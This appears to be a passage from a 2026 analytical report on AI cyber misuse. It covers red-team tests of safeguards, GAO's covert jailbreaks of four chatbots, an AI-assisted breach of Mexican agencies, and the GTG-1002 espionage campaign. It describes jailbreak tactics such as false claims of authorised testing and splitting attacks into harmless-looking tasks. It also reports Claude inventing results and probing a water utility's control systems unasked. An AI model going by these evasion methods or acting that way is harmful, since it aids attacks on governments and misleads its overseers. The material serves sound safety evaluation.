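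Three specialist firms also tested the safeguards, mostly on that same version of Opus 4.8. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and got the model to exploit a vulnerability in a web browser. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but these did not work on other tasks. It then spent about five more days using a published method to look for a universal jailbreak. It found none, though it got some single answers and made limited progress with agents, a pattern the institute had also seen.

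The other firms had less success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files for extortion) and failed. It found that the classifiers reacted to suspicious words and also, once enough pieces had appeared, to the overall pattern of the work. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks.

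The automated attacker was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing. It completed 73% of the tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Because the same attacker targeted all three models, these results are better evidence of improvement than a comparison between different teams. However, they cover only one attacker, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

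### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra with cyber jailbreaks that people had reported for earlier models, and with systematic variations on them. None led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. The failure of the variations is the more useful finding, because it suggests that OpenAI had done more than block particular known attacks. OpenAI then searched for new methods and found jailbreaks that did get Astra to help develop exploits.

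Unlike outsiders, the internal testers could read both Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. Four private organisations, working with less information, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI says these organisations received feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. It does not say that they could read the monitor's reasoning, as the testers of GPT-5.6 could.

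The criteria had changed too. To qualify, a jailbreak of Astra had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work. For cybersecurity, OpenAI judged that ability with ExploitBench. The private organisations may therefore have found some real jailbreaks that were too narrow, or too damaging to the model's performance, to count. Finding no qualifying jailbreaks is a weaker result than finding none at all, but it is still a good one for a model as capable as Astra.

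OpenAI reports about 200,000 hours of computing for one part of the automated search on Astra, not counting the computing that the attacking models used. The figure is therefore not directly comparable to the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers find more with the same amount of computing. Hours of computing show that a company made a serious effort, but they are weak evidence of how many jailbreaks remain.

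OpenAI's account of Astra's red-teaming includes no test by the UK institute (AISI), whose findings were the least reassuring part of the GPT-5.6 results. AISI's own posts up to 26 October 2026 also list no study of Astra's safeguards against misuse. AISI may still have run one, since OpenAI, not AISI, published the institute's work on GPT-5.6's safeguards. As of that date, though, neither source gave the public a government test of Astra's safeguards to compare with OpenAI's own.

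Anthropic made a more limited claim about its next model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". Critical is the highest of five levels on a scale Anthropic proposed in the summer, so the statement does not rule out serious jailbreaks at the level below.

### Time as a measure of safety

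People often summarise these exercises by how long the testers took to break the safeguards. The UK institute has used this measure for several years, and Davies (2025) called it "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work. He compared two models released six months apart. The institute needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the later one's, about 40 times as long.

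Part of that increase comes from a difference in what the testers timed. For the earlier model, they used a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes was the time it took to apply it. For the later model, they had to do more work. This is still progress, since anyone who can search the web could jailbreak a model that is vulnerable to a public attack. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report, on models released up to October 2025, describes a similar increase. According to Computer Weekly, the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, though every system remained vulnerable.

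The subject of the request mattered just as much. On one model, the institute took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Times also varied between developers, from about 30 minutes for some of their latest models to about five hours for others. Davies attributed these differences to where companies had invested effort. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

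A government therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak, or that a company with strong biological safeguards has equally strong safeguards against hacking. But these figures are from 2025, and developers have since put much more work into cybersecurity. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every major launch since February 2026.

In its spring 2026 test of GPT-5.5, the institute still developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

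| Model and testers | Time or effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, UK institute | Six hours | A universal jailbreak that also worked in agentic tasks |
| Claude Fable 5, UK institute | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of agentic tasks |
| GPT-5.6, UK institute | Often within hours, over several rounds | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some of which completed long tasks |
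| Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's, public competition | About 1,000 hours in total | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| GPT-6 Astra, four private organisations | No total published | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The institute warned against reading the table as a ranking of Fable 5 above GPT-5.6. It said that the time it had spent on Fable 5 did not measure how strong the model's safeguards were relative to others, because the testing period was short and it had to adapt its methods as it went. The institute may also have been better prepared by the time it finished testing GPT-5.6, which came out a month later.

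Even for a single model, the number of hours reported for a test can mean several things. Five people working for six hours put in 30 hours of work, and a team may spend months building tools before the timed test begins. A test that ends without a jailbreak gives only a minimum, so 10a Labs' 20-hour test shows only that its task would take that team more than 20 hours. A jailbreak that takes an expert a week to find may take a beginner a minute to copy if the expert publishes it.

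The testers also improve. Davies said his team had responded to each advance by developers with more sophisticated attacks, and he expected this to continue wherever attackers were determined. If the institute takes six hours to break one model and six hours to break its successor, the successor's safeguards may still be much stronger. In that case, the newer model would be noticeably harder to break only for criminals whose methods had not kept up with the institute's.

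## The US audit office's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, posed as ordinary customers and tried to get attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used AI chatbots in the United States. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Red-teamers, by contrast, usually work with the developer's knowledge, and sometimes with inside access to the safeguards.

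GAO gave two chatbots a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two a scenario involving an attack on the electrical grid. Both grid plans were for physical attacks, so none of the plans was for a cyberattack. GAO covered hacking in a separate report, *AI and Cybersecurity*, released two days later. That report's examples of AI-assisted attacks come from industry reporting, not covert tests.

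The tests are still relevant to cyberattacks on governments because the electrical grid is a critical system, and safeguards should block help with attacking it by any method. Both physical and digital attacks also begin with research into which facilities matter and where they are. Much of that information is public, and a chatbot can gather and organise it quickly. The study is therefore most informative about this early stage, and provides little evidence about whether the same chatbots would have written an exploit or helped an intruder move through a network.

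The times in the study don't apply to hacking either, because a single model can be much better protected on some subjects than on others, as the UK AI Security Institute found. OpenAI's topic filter for GPT-5.6, a model it released after GAO's tests, does not screen for physical attacks, so a question about one might never reach the slower monitor that examines questions about hacking. If the chatbots GAO tested had similar safeguards, help with hacking may have been harder to get than help with physical attacks.

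### Posing as ordinary customers

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's essay on GAO's report, describes how the investigators worked. They used individual accounts and posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They began on the free versions and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. They would end a test when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

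The investigators first tried prewritten prompts from the US standards agency NIST, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed against all four chatbots. They then improvised, basing each new prompt on the chatbot's previous answers, and got past the safeguards of all four. GAO calls the techniques common.

Similarly, in the tests of Claude Fable 5, publicly known jailbreaks failed and newly developed ones got some answers. Reading a refusal and trying something else may take more persistence than technical skill.

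However, GAO did not show that a beginner could do the same. Its investigators pretended to know little about AI, but they had studied published jailbreaks, could consult experts, and had the job of continuing to try. A real beginner might have taken much longer or given up. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours, which was less than half the time allowed. These times are for a first usable result, because the investigators stopped once they had potentially feasible information. They might have got more detailed or accurate plans if they had continued.

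### Whether the safeguards failed

Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. GAO's written report describes how the safeguards triggered and investigators then circumvented them. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said more bluntly that the safeguards had "failed". The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-run comparison of coverage by 11 outlets, found that they differed in which description they put first.

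Walsh's word is fair if the purpose of a safeguard is to keep dangerous information from the user, because every user in these tests got that information. But a refusal may still deter someone less determined. It also gives the company a warning, since account review is meant to catch patterns such as a customer repeatedly rewording a request for an attack plan after several refusals.

Account review seems to have come too late, since a real attacker could have copied the plan before the companies acted. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day, and GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

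The same delay might matter less in a cyberattack. Someone who uses an agent to work through a government network may depend on the model for days, so a suspension on the second day could stop the attack partway through. But someone who asks for a written plan can use it without the account once it is finished.

### How GAO checked the plans

GAO called information viable if it would probably let someone carry out a plan based on it. To judge this, its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist in keeping operations running at an association of electric companies. According to Brinsa, they also looked for the materials the chatbots recommended, checked whether a seller would have to report the purchase, and visited some of the proposed sites.

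The investigators did not build a device or attack anything, and GAO says it could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. Its definition also excludes whether an attack would succeed, since that could depend on traffic, weather or the police.

The visits revealed that one chatbot had put roads in the wrong place and that another plan had overlooked a physical obstruction (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). An attacker who visited the site would probably notice such errors and adjust, so they don't refute GAO's judgement. But the attacker would still have had work to do, and someone who simply trusted the chatbot might have failed.

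These checks are still a strength of the study. Many tests of safeguards stop once a model gives a forbidden answer, without checking whether the answer is any good. GAO consulted people with relevant experience and compared the plans with real places. A similar study of hacking could go further and rely less on expert opinion, because investigators can run an exploit against a copy of a system and see whether it works.

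### What four tests can establish

The investigators tested each chatbot once, on one scenario. Their successes show that a determined person could get past each product's safeguards, but one attempt per chatbot is too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed. A single attempt could succeed even if only 5% of similar attempts worked.

The four results together are stronger evidence than any one alone. If all four chatbots had the same chance of complying and the tests were independent, the probability of four successes out of four would be below 5% unless that chance was above about 47%. But the chatbots had different safeguards, and the investigators may have applied what they learned from one test to the next. According to The Stochastic Parrot, GAO's report acknowledges that the sample was not statistically significant.

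GAO assigned the chatbots to scenarios at random, so it could not pair a product with a scenario it expected that product to handle badly. But each chatbot faced only one scenario, so nobody can tell whether a result was due to the chatbot or to the subject. A chatbot that helped with the grid attack, for example, might have refused to help with an explosive.

GAO also labelled the chatbots A to D without naming them. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO redacted specific results and model information to prevent misuse of its work. This is a reasonable precaution, because attackers could use the chatbot that was easiest to bypass if they knew which it was. But it also means that neither the public nor a government agency choosing a supplier can use the tests to compare the companies' safeguards.

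An attacker can try every chatbot, so the overall risk depends heavily on the weakest one. If each of four chatbots independently complied with a jailbreak attempt half the time, at least one would comply in about 94% of cases. Improving one company's safeguards would therefore reduce the risk less than its own test results suggest.

The study provides much less evidence about uplift than about safeguards. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO timed the chatbots but not anyone doing the same work with a search engine or without AI, so it had no baseline. The claim is plausible, because chatbots are very good at collecting and organising scattered information. But the study doesn't show how much time they saved, or whether a person working without one would have produced a worse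 plan.

A better test could give the same task to two groups with similar experience, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine. Experts could grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If both groups did equally well, the safeguards would still have failed to withhold the information, but that would matter less.

### The companies' replies

GAO interviewed officials from all four companies and printed their letters in its report. According to ABC News, all four told GAO that they had taken steps to improve their models and safeguards since the tests. Mascaro quotes Google as saying that GAO had tested earlier models and that the company continues to improve its models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

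Google's objection is partly reasonable, because the tests took place before the release of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and people were using different products by the time the public read about the tests. But a newer model is not always harder to jailbreak, as OpenAI found with the models it released in the same month as GAO's report. Brinsa objects that "promises are not reruns", and GAO would have to repeat its tests to find out whether the companies' changes had worked.

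In its reply, Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it took GAO's findings seriously but could not verify them. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, so Anthropic may have received the results without enough of the conversations to check them.

OpenAI wrote in its letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that only three, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy expectations. GAO looked at what its investigators had obtained by the end and concluded that ChatGPT had supplied enough for a viable attack plan.

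Both could be right. The three substandard responses might have contained the most important information, in which case their low percentage isn't reassuring. Or most of the plan might have come from the other 322 responses, each acceptable alone. Brinsa favours something like the second explanation and contrasts grading single answers with reading whole conversations. The published figure isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct, but in either case a company that judges its safeguards by the share of acceptable answers could miss a serious failure.

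The fix depends on which explanation is right. If three answers caused most of the harm, OpenAI needs a model or monitor that detects such answers more reliably. If the harm came from many individually acceptable answers, a monitor has to assess the whole conversation, as it must when an attacker divides a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks.

GAO recognised that the companies would keep refining their safeguards, but their assurances did not change its conclusion. Walsh told reporters that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous" and that its misuse is a growing risk to the country. The tests support the first claim better than the second, because they took place in a single spring and can't show whether the risk was growing.

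### The reaction in Congress

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, requested the study as the senior minority member of the Joint Economic Committee. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and Mascaro reports that one of her first hearings there will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. Hassan said the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that, without action by Congress, a major attack planned with AI was only a matter of time.

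GAO's results give her good reason to question the companies about their safeguards. They support her prediction less strongly, because an attacker also needs intent, materials and the ability to avoid the police, and GAO did not measure how much a chatbot changes the chance of an attack. The hearing could usefully establish whether anyone has repeated the tests on current models, and whether GAO could run similar tests with requests for hacking help.

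## The breach of Mexican government agencies

Someone used two AI products to break into Mexican government networks and copy data from them a few months before GAO ran its tests, in which investigators never acted on the plans they obtained. Gambit Security, the Israeli startup that uncovered the breach, attributes it to one unidentified operator, who was active from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and began with the federal tax authority.

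The operator did most of the work inside the networks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can write software and run commands. The operator also used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, mainly to interpret the retrieved data.

Gambit announced the breach in late February 2026 and published a full technical report on 10 April. It delayed the report to give the affected organisations more time to respond, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Gambit has not linked the operator to any known group and doesn't believe a foreign government was involved. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said the operator wanted every government identity they could get. The operator also seems to have chosen some targets along the way, he said in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data*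 (2026).

### The attacker's own records

Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to observe hackers online when they found long conversations with Claude about Mexican government systems. The attacker had left these logs publicly accessible, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* (2026). Gambit also recovered scripts and other files from servers the attacker controlled.

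Gambit had the requests, the commands and many of the results together, which is rare. Investigators usually have to reconstruct a break-in from traces on the victim's machines, which seldom show whether a person or a model wrote a given command. An AI company can read the conversation but may not know what happened on the victim's network. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) contrasts this case with a state-linked campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which outside researchers disputed because the company published no technical traces for them to check.

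The records cover 34 sessions, in which the operator sent 1,088 prompts and the AI ran 5,317 commands. The AI averaged about five commands per prompt and more than 150 per session.

Gambit attributes about 75% of the commands run remotely on the victims' systems to Claude Code. This figure shows how active the agent was, but it is a poor measure of how much the agent contributed to the breach. An agent may run ten small commands to learn what an expert would learn from one, and a single password typed in by the operator could have mattered more than a hundred routine checks. Expert Insights describes the campaign as a mixture of manual work and automation.

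A program fed GPT-4.1 data from 305 internal servers, and the model produced 2,597 reports, which the operator gave to Claude to help plan the next moves. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could see the whole attack from its own records. OpenAI would have received a stream of requests to summarise technical information about servers, which an ordinary IT department might also send. The attack is a real example of the divided projects that OpenAI later planned for, but it was harder to spot because the work was split between competitors' products.

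Check Point Research also points out that all the AI-assisted operations in its digest came to light because an attacker made a mistake or an AI company noticed something, and none were discovered through the victims' own defences. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers, and a more careful one could have breached the same agencies in the same way without anyone learning that a model was involved.

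### How the safeguards behaved

Claude did not comply at first. It warned the operator about signs of malicious intent and, in one reply that Gambit released, pointed to "red flags" in the request. Claude began to cooperate after the operator claimed to be doing authorised security testing. Gambit found that getting past the safeguards took about 40 minutes.

Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government...* quotes Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, as saying that throughout the campaign Claude questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to make particular tools. The jailbreak was broad, since it got help at several stages of the intrusion, but it did not unlock everything the operator wanted.

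The refusals seem to have had little lasting effect, since the operator continued for about seven weeks. It was sensible for Claude to ask for proof of authorisation, but it could not have checked whether any proof was genuine.

The 40 minutes the jailbreak took are not comparable to the hours that the UK AI Security Institute needed for later models, because the operator only had to get enough help to continue and was not trying to meet a tester's definition of success. The campaign's length is more troubling than the speed of the jailbreak, because account review had thousands of commands against government networks to detect the misuse from.

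Nobody has publicly reported when Anthropic first noticed the activity. A representative told Claims Journal that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The wording suggests that Anthropic acted after hearing from Gambit, though it may have detected some of the activity earlier. The representative confirmed that the user had kept probing Claude until a jailbreak worked and that the model had still refused some requests. Anthropic said that it uses such cases to train Claude and that its newer Claude Opus 4.6 included probes that could disrupt misuse. These probes were a forerunner of the classifiers on its later models.

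OpenAI's reply is harder to reconcile with the evidence. The company said that its tools had refused to comply and that it had identified the operator's attempts to break its rules and banned the accounts. Yet Gambit counted 2,597 reports from GPT-4.1. Gambit also said ChatGPT had advised the operator on how to move through networks, which credentials certain systems required, and how likely detection was.

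Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have been describing only the requests it recognised as violations, while most of the analysis passed as ordinary work. If so, its safeguards missed most of the misuse, despite the refusals it mentioned. OpenAI also may not have known the extent of the use, since it made its statement about six weeks before the full report. VPNCentral, writing after the April report, found no post about the case on either company's website.

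### What the attacker took

Gambit puts the total at about 150 gigabytes. The largest sets of records came from the tax authority and from Mexico City's civil registry of births, marriages and deaths. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions...* reports the number of civil registry records, which Live Science prints as "295 civil records", presumably a mistake.

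| Kind of record | Number reported |
|---|---|
| Taxpayers | 195 million |
| Mexico City civil registry | 220 million |
| Vehicle registrations | 15.5 million |
| Property owners | 3.6 million |
| Other property records | 2.28 million |

Check Point Research says the breach also affected patient files and electoral systems, and Claims Journal mentions voter records and government employees' credentials. SOCRadar, another security company, warns that such a combination of data could enable coercion and political misuse as well as fraud.

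*Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) describes the 195 million as records of individuals and entities, so they include companies. A tax authority presumably also keeps records of people who have died or moved away, and the civil registry can hold several entries for one person. Some headlines reported the figure as a number of citizens, but Mexico has only about 130 million people.

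The amount of stolen data also limits how detailed it can be. Dividing 150 gigabytes among 195 million taxpayers leaves about 770 bytes each, roughly the length of a short paragraph. If the 150 gigabytes cover every record in the table, the average falls to about 340 bytes. That is enough for a name, an address and a tax number, but not for a tax return or a scanned certificate. Compression could make room for several times as much text, and the attacker may have reached some databases without copying all of them. Still, Sela's phrase "detailed tax records" probably doesn't apply to all 195 million taxpayers.

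Gambit's count of the victims changed between its two publications. In March, *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) reported ten government agencies and a financial institution. *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* (ThaiCERT, 2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, reported at least ten agencies "including one financial institution". Accounts of the April report give nine agencies. If ThaiCERT's version is right, the simplest explanation is that Gambit first counted the financial institution among the ten and later left it out. Alternatively, Gambit may have dropped an agency after examining the files more closely. Nine is the better figure in either case, since it comes from the longer investigation.

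### The agencies' denials

Some of the alleged victims disputed the breach. Mexico's national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. The state government of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems and said only federal networks were affected. Claims Journal received no immediate comment from the tax authority, the other state governments, Mexico City's civil registry or Monterrey's water utility.

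SC Media, however, lists the tax authority among those that dismissed the report. An earlier denial may have caused confusion. Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025), published on 30 December, reports that the authority rejected a claim that hackers had broken into its mobile invoicing app and were selling 120,000 digital receipts. No public evidence connects that claim to the operator Gambit was tracking. Mexican officials also said in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but they didn't give enough detail to show whether this was one of them. According to VPNCentral, the authorities still had not confirmed the attack by April.

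In a third incident, in late January 2026, a criminal group called Chronus leaked 2.3 terabytes of data from Mexican federal, state and political party institutions, including the tax authority. TV Azteca (2026) reports that the leak affected more than 36 million people. With so much stolen data in circulation, finding Mexican tax records online would not by itself prove that they came from the breach Gambit describes.

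Gambit's evidence is stronger because the attacker's files include commands and their output. A second company, Dragos, examined more than 350 of the files and reached compatible conclusions about one victim, the water utility. But Gambit had supplied the files, and Dragos looked closely only at the utility, so it did not independently confirm the thefts from the tax authority or the electoral institute.

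The electoral institute's statement that it found no intrusion could be true even if Gambit's account is correct, because the institute's monitoring may have missed it. Check Point Research's observation about victims' defences makes this quite plausible. Jalisco's flat denial, however, contradicts Gambit's account. An outside investigator would need to compare the attacker's files with the agencies' logs to settle the matter.

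The agencies have an interest in denying a breach, and Gambit could benefit from a dramatic story because it sells security services. It announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its first findings. Alon Gromakov, its chief executive, said that AI was "changing all the game rules we have ever known". CovertSwarm, a security firm that tests its clients' defences by attacking them, called some of the February wording imprecise marketing. It said Gambit had blurred the difference between Claude suggesting passwords to try and Claude finding real ones, and that it was unclear whether anyone had tested the attack plans in the reports.

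These were fair criticisms of the first announcement. The April report addresses some of them by counting the commands the agent ran. But a command can run and still achieve nothing, so the counts are better evidence of effort than of success. The attempt on the water utility's control systems is an example.

### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026 the operator broke into the office network of the utility that provides water and drainage to the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, to examine this part of the attack. Most of the files Dragos received were malicious scripts written by AI.

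The operator had asked Claude to survey the office network. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude identified a server connecting that network to the operational technology, though nobody had told it what the server was or asked it to look for such a server. Claude judged the server a valuable target, researched it and made many automated attempts to log in. All of them failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the operator had reached the operational technology.

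Dragos says the techniques were well known and publicly documented, and it does not think that current models give attackers any new abilities specific to industrial systems. It is concerned that the models make these systems more visible to an intruder who is already inside an office network. Claude recognised the connection to industrial systems within hours, while a person mapping the network by hand would normally take considerably longer. The operator showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems and had apparently not set out to attack them.

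This is probably the best evidence of uplift in the case, because the model supplied knowledge the operator seems to have lacked. It also shows a risk peculiar to agents, that a person who wants to steal identities may end up with an unplanned attack on the water supply. The right point to refuse would have been hard to identify. Anthropic's current rules completely prohibit sabotaging a water system, but an attempt to log in comes before any sabotage and would be normal work in an authorised test.

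The evidence for physical danger is much weaker. Dragos writes that Claude helped to develop a "viable access pathway", which seems overstated because the pathway did not work. Even after a successful login, the operator would have needed to understand the plant to damage it deliberately, although an intruder without that knowledge can also break things by accident. Dragos also has a commercial interest, since it sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends more of it, which makes its refusal to describe the incident as a new kind of attack more credible.

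### AI, skill and old systems

Weaknesses in the agencies' systems explain much of the breach. Gambit found evidence that the operator exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. Hackread's account of the April report lists unpatched software as one reason the attack succeeded, and Valverde points to poor management of passwords and other credentials. The Chronus leak was about 15 times as large, and TV Azteca attributes it to weak cybersecurity legislation, frequent changes of government and limited spending on technology. Mexican agencies were clearly losing large amounts of data for reasons that had little to do with language model safeguards.

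The failed logins at the water utility support the same view. Claude had correctly identified the target and was fast and persistent, but none of that helped once the password guesses failed. Dragos concludes that organisations without basic protections are at the greatest risk, because a model can apply familiar techniques to exposed systems very quickly.

The operator's level of skill is less clear. Thomson Reuters judges that the operator lacked technical literacy, and a careful professional would not have left complete records of the crime on an open server. But the operator also ran a campaign against nine agencies for weeks, did some of the work by hand, and connected products from two companies so that each used the other's output. Claude may have written most of the software for this, but the operator still had to think of the arrangement and keep it running.

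Later attackers in the region were also both capable and careless. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, studied intrusions from spring 2026 whose targets included Mexican federal ministries, a transport organisation, and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers repeatedly failed to copy protected files and went through a numbered series of corrected scripts before they succeeded. They also left exposed a server that hosted an interface for chatting with AI models. Unit 42 takes the repeated corrections as a sign that a model wrote the scripts, but people also number their failed drafts, and the chat interface is better evidence. Unit 42 discusses Gambit's findings alongside its own but does not say that the same operator was behind both sets of intrusions.

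Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The Mexican case fits this conclusion if "sophisticated" refers to the number of victims and the amount of work, but less well if it refers to technique, since Dragos found nothing novel in the tools.

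AI's largest effect was on how much work one person could do. The operator had more than 400 custom attack scripts, and Dragos estimates that Claude reduced days or weeks of tool-building to hours. One program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. The 2,597 reports on stolen server data are an even clearer example. If each had taken a human analyst 20 minutes, the full set would have taken about 870 hours, or more than five months of full-time work, but the whole campaign lasted about seven weeks. A criminal group could have hired people to do this, but a lone operator probably could not have done it without AI.

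Without these models, the operator could probably still have broken into some of the agencies, because their systems were old and exposed, but would have reached fewer of them and understood much less of what was there. This judgement can't be checked directly, because the records show everything the operator asked Claude to do, but not what the same person could have done alone or with a free model that has no safeguards.

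## Misuse by state-linked hackers, as AI companies report it

AI companies publish threat reports about people they catch misusing their models. These reports are the main public evidence that hackers working for one government have used commercial models to attack another. In the Mexican breach, Gambit recovered the attacker's files, but most cases in threat reports are based on records that only the AI company holds.

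### How a company finds misuse

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, the team gets leads from automated detection, staff who enforce Anthropic's rules, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, identify who is behind it if the evidence allows, and ban the accounts.

Few accounts banned for cyber misuse end up in a published case. In one study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for such misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its September 2026 threat report, which covers a partly overlapping period, describes six groups in its section on hacking. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity for the report, so these cases are a poor guide to ordinary misuse.

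An AI company can read a user's requests, the model's answers and the record of an agent's commands, but it can't see which commands the attacker typed by hand, what they asked another company's model, or what happened to any stolen data.

Attackers can also hide their activity by using other customers' accounts. Programs access a model with a key, a secret code that determines which customer pays, and criminals steal and sell these keys. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. Account review is much less effective in such a case because the suspicious pattern is spread across the histories of innocent customers.

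### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored, and reports that it used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

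Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, some of them at government agencies, but did not give an exact number or name the victims. If a handful means about five, the group got into about one in six of its targets. The true number of intrusions could be higher because Anthropic counted only those its investigators could validate.

The group got past Claude's refusal training by claiming to work for security firms doing defensive tests and by dividing the campaign into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. Monitoring across many requests detected the campaign after checks on single requests had failed, but by then the group had broken into several networks.

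Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. It based the estimate on the number and speed of requests, which at their peak arrived several times a second, faster than a person could type.

The percentage depends on what Anthropic counted, which it does not specify. In its example of finding and exploiting a vulnerability, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time would be about 3 or 4%. That excludes the work of building the software that coordinated the agents, which Claude may have helped with. Like the command counts from Mexico, the percentage is better evidence of effort than of whether the attacks succeeded.

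Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's investigators had the same problem, because a message from Claude reporting a break-in did not prove that one had happened.

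### The missing indicators

Anthropic's 13-page report on GTG-1002 contains no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or digital fingerprints of their files, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Security companies often publish them with their accounts of attacks. Check Point Research noted that outside researchers disputed Anthropic's account because it lacked them.

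The criticism is fair, because without indicators or named victims, a government that suspects it was a target can't check for itself, and other security companies can't tell whether they have been tracking the same group under another name. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but gives no reason in its report for withholding indicators from everyone else.

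One good reason may have been that the group relied overwhelmingly on common open-source security tools, so fingerprints of its files would also have matched files used in many legitimate security tests. Server addresses would still have been useful, though they go out of date quickly.

But an outside reviewer would have needed access to a good sample of the attackers' conversations with Claude to check the most striking claim, that Claude did most of the work. Indicators such as server addresses can help to show that someone broke into a network, and may help to show who it was, but not how much of the work Claude did.

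The attribution to China is also less certain than Anthropic's first report suggests. The report states it as fact but gives no evidence. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". Anthropic wrote of a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" when it mentioned the case again in September 2026. The cautious wording fits the public evidence better, because a company that mainly sees a user's requests often has to infer who employs the user from their language, working habits and choice of targets.

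Anthropic's September 2026 report does print indicators for several of its cases, which makes them easier to check than GTG-1002.

### An extortion campaign with government victims

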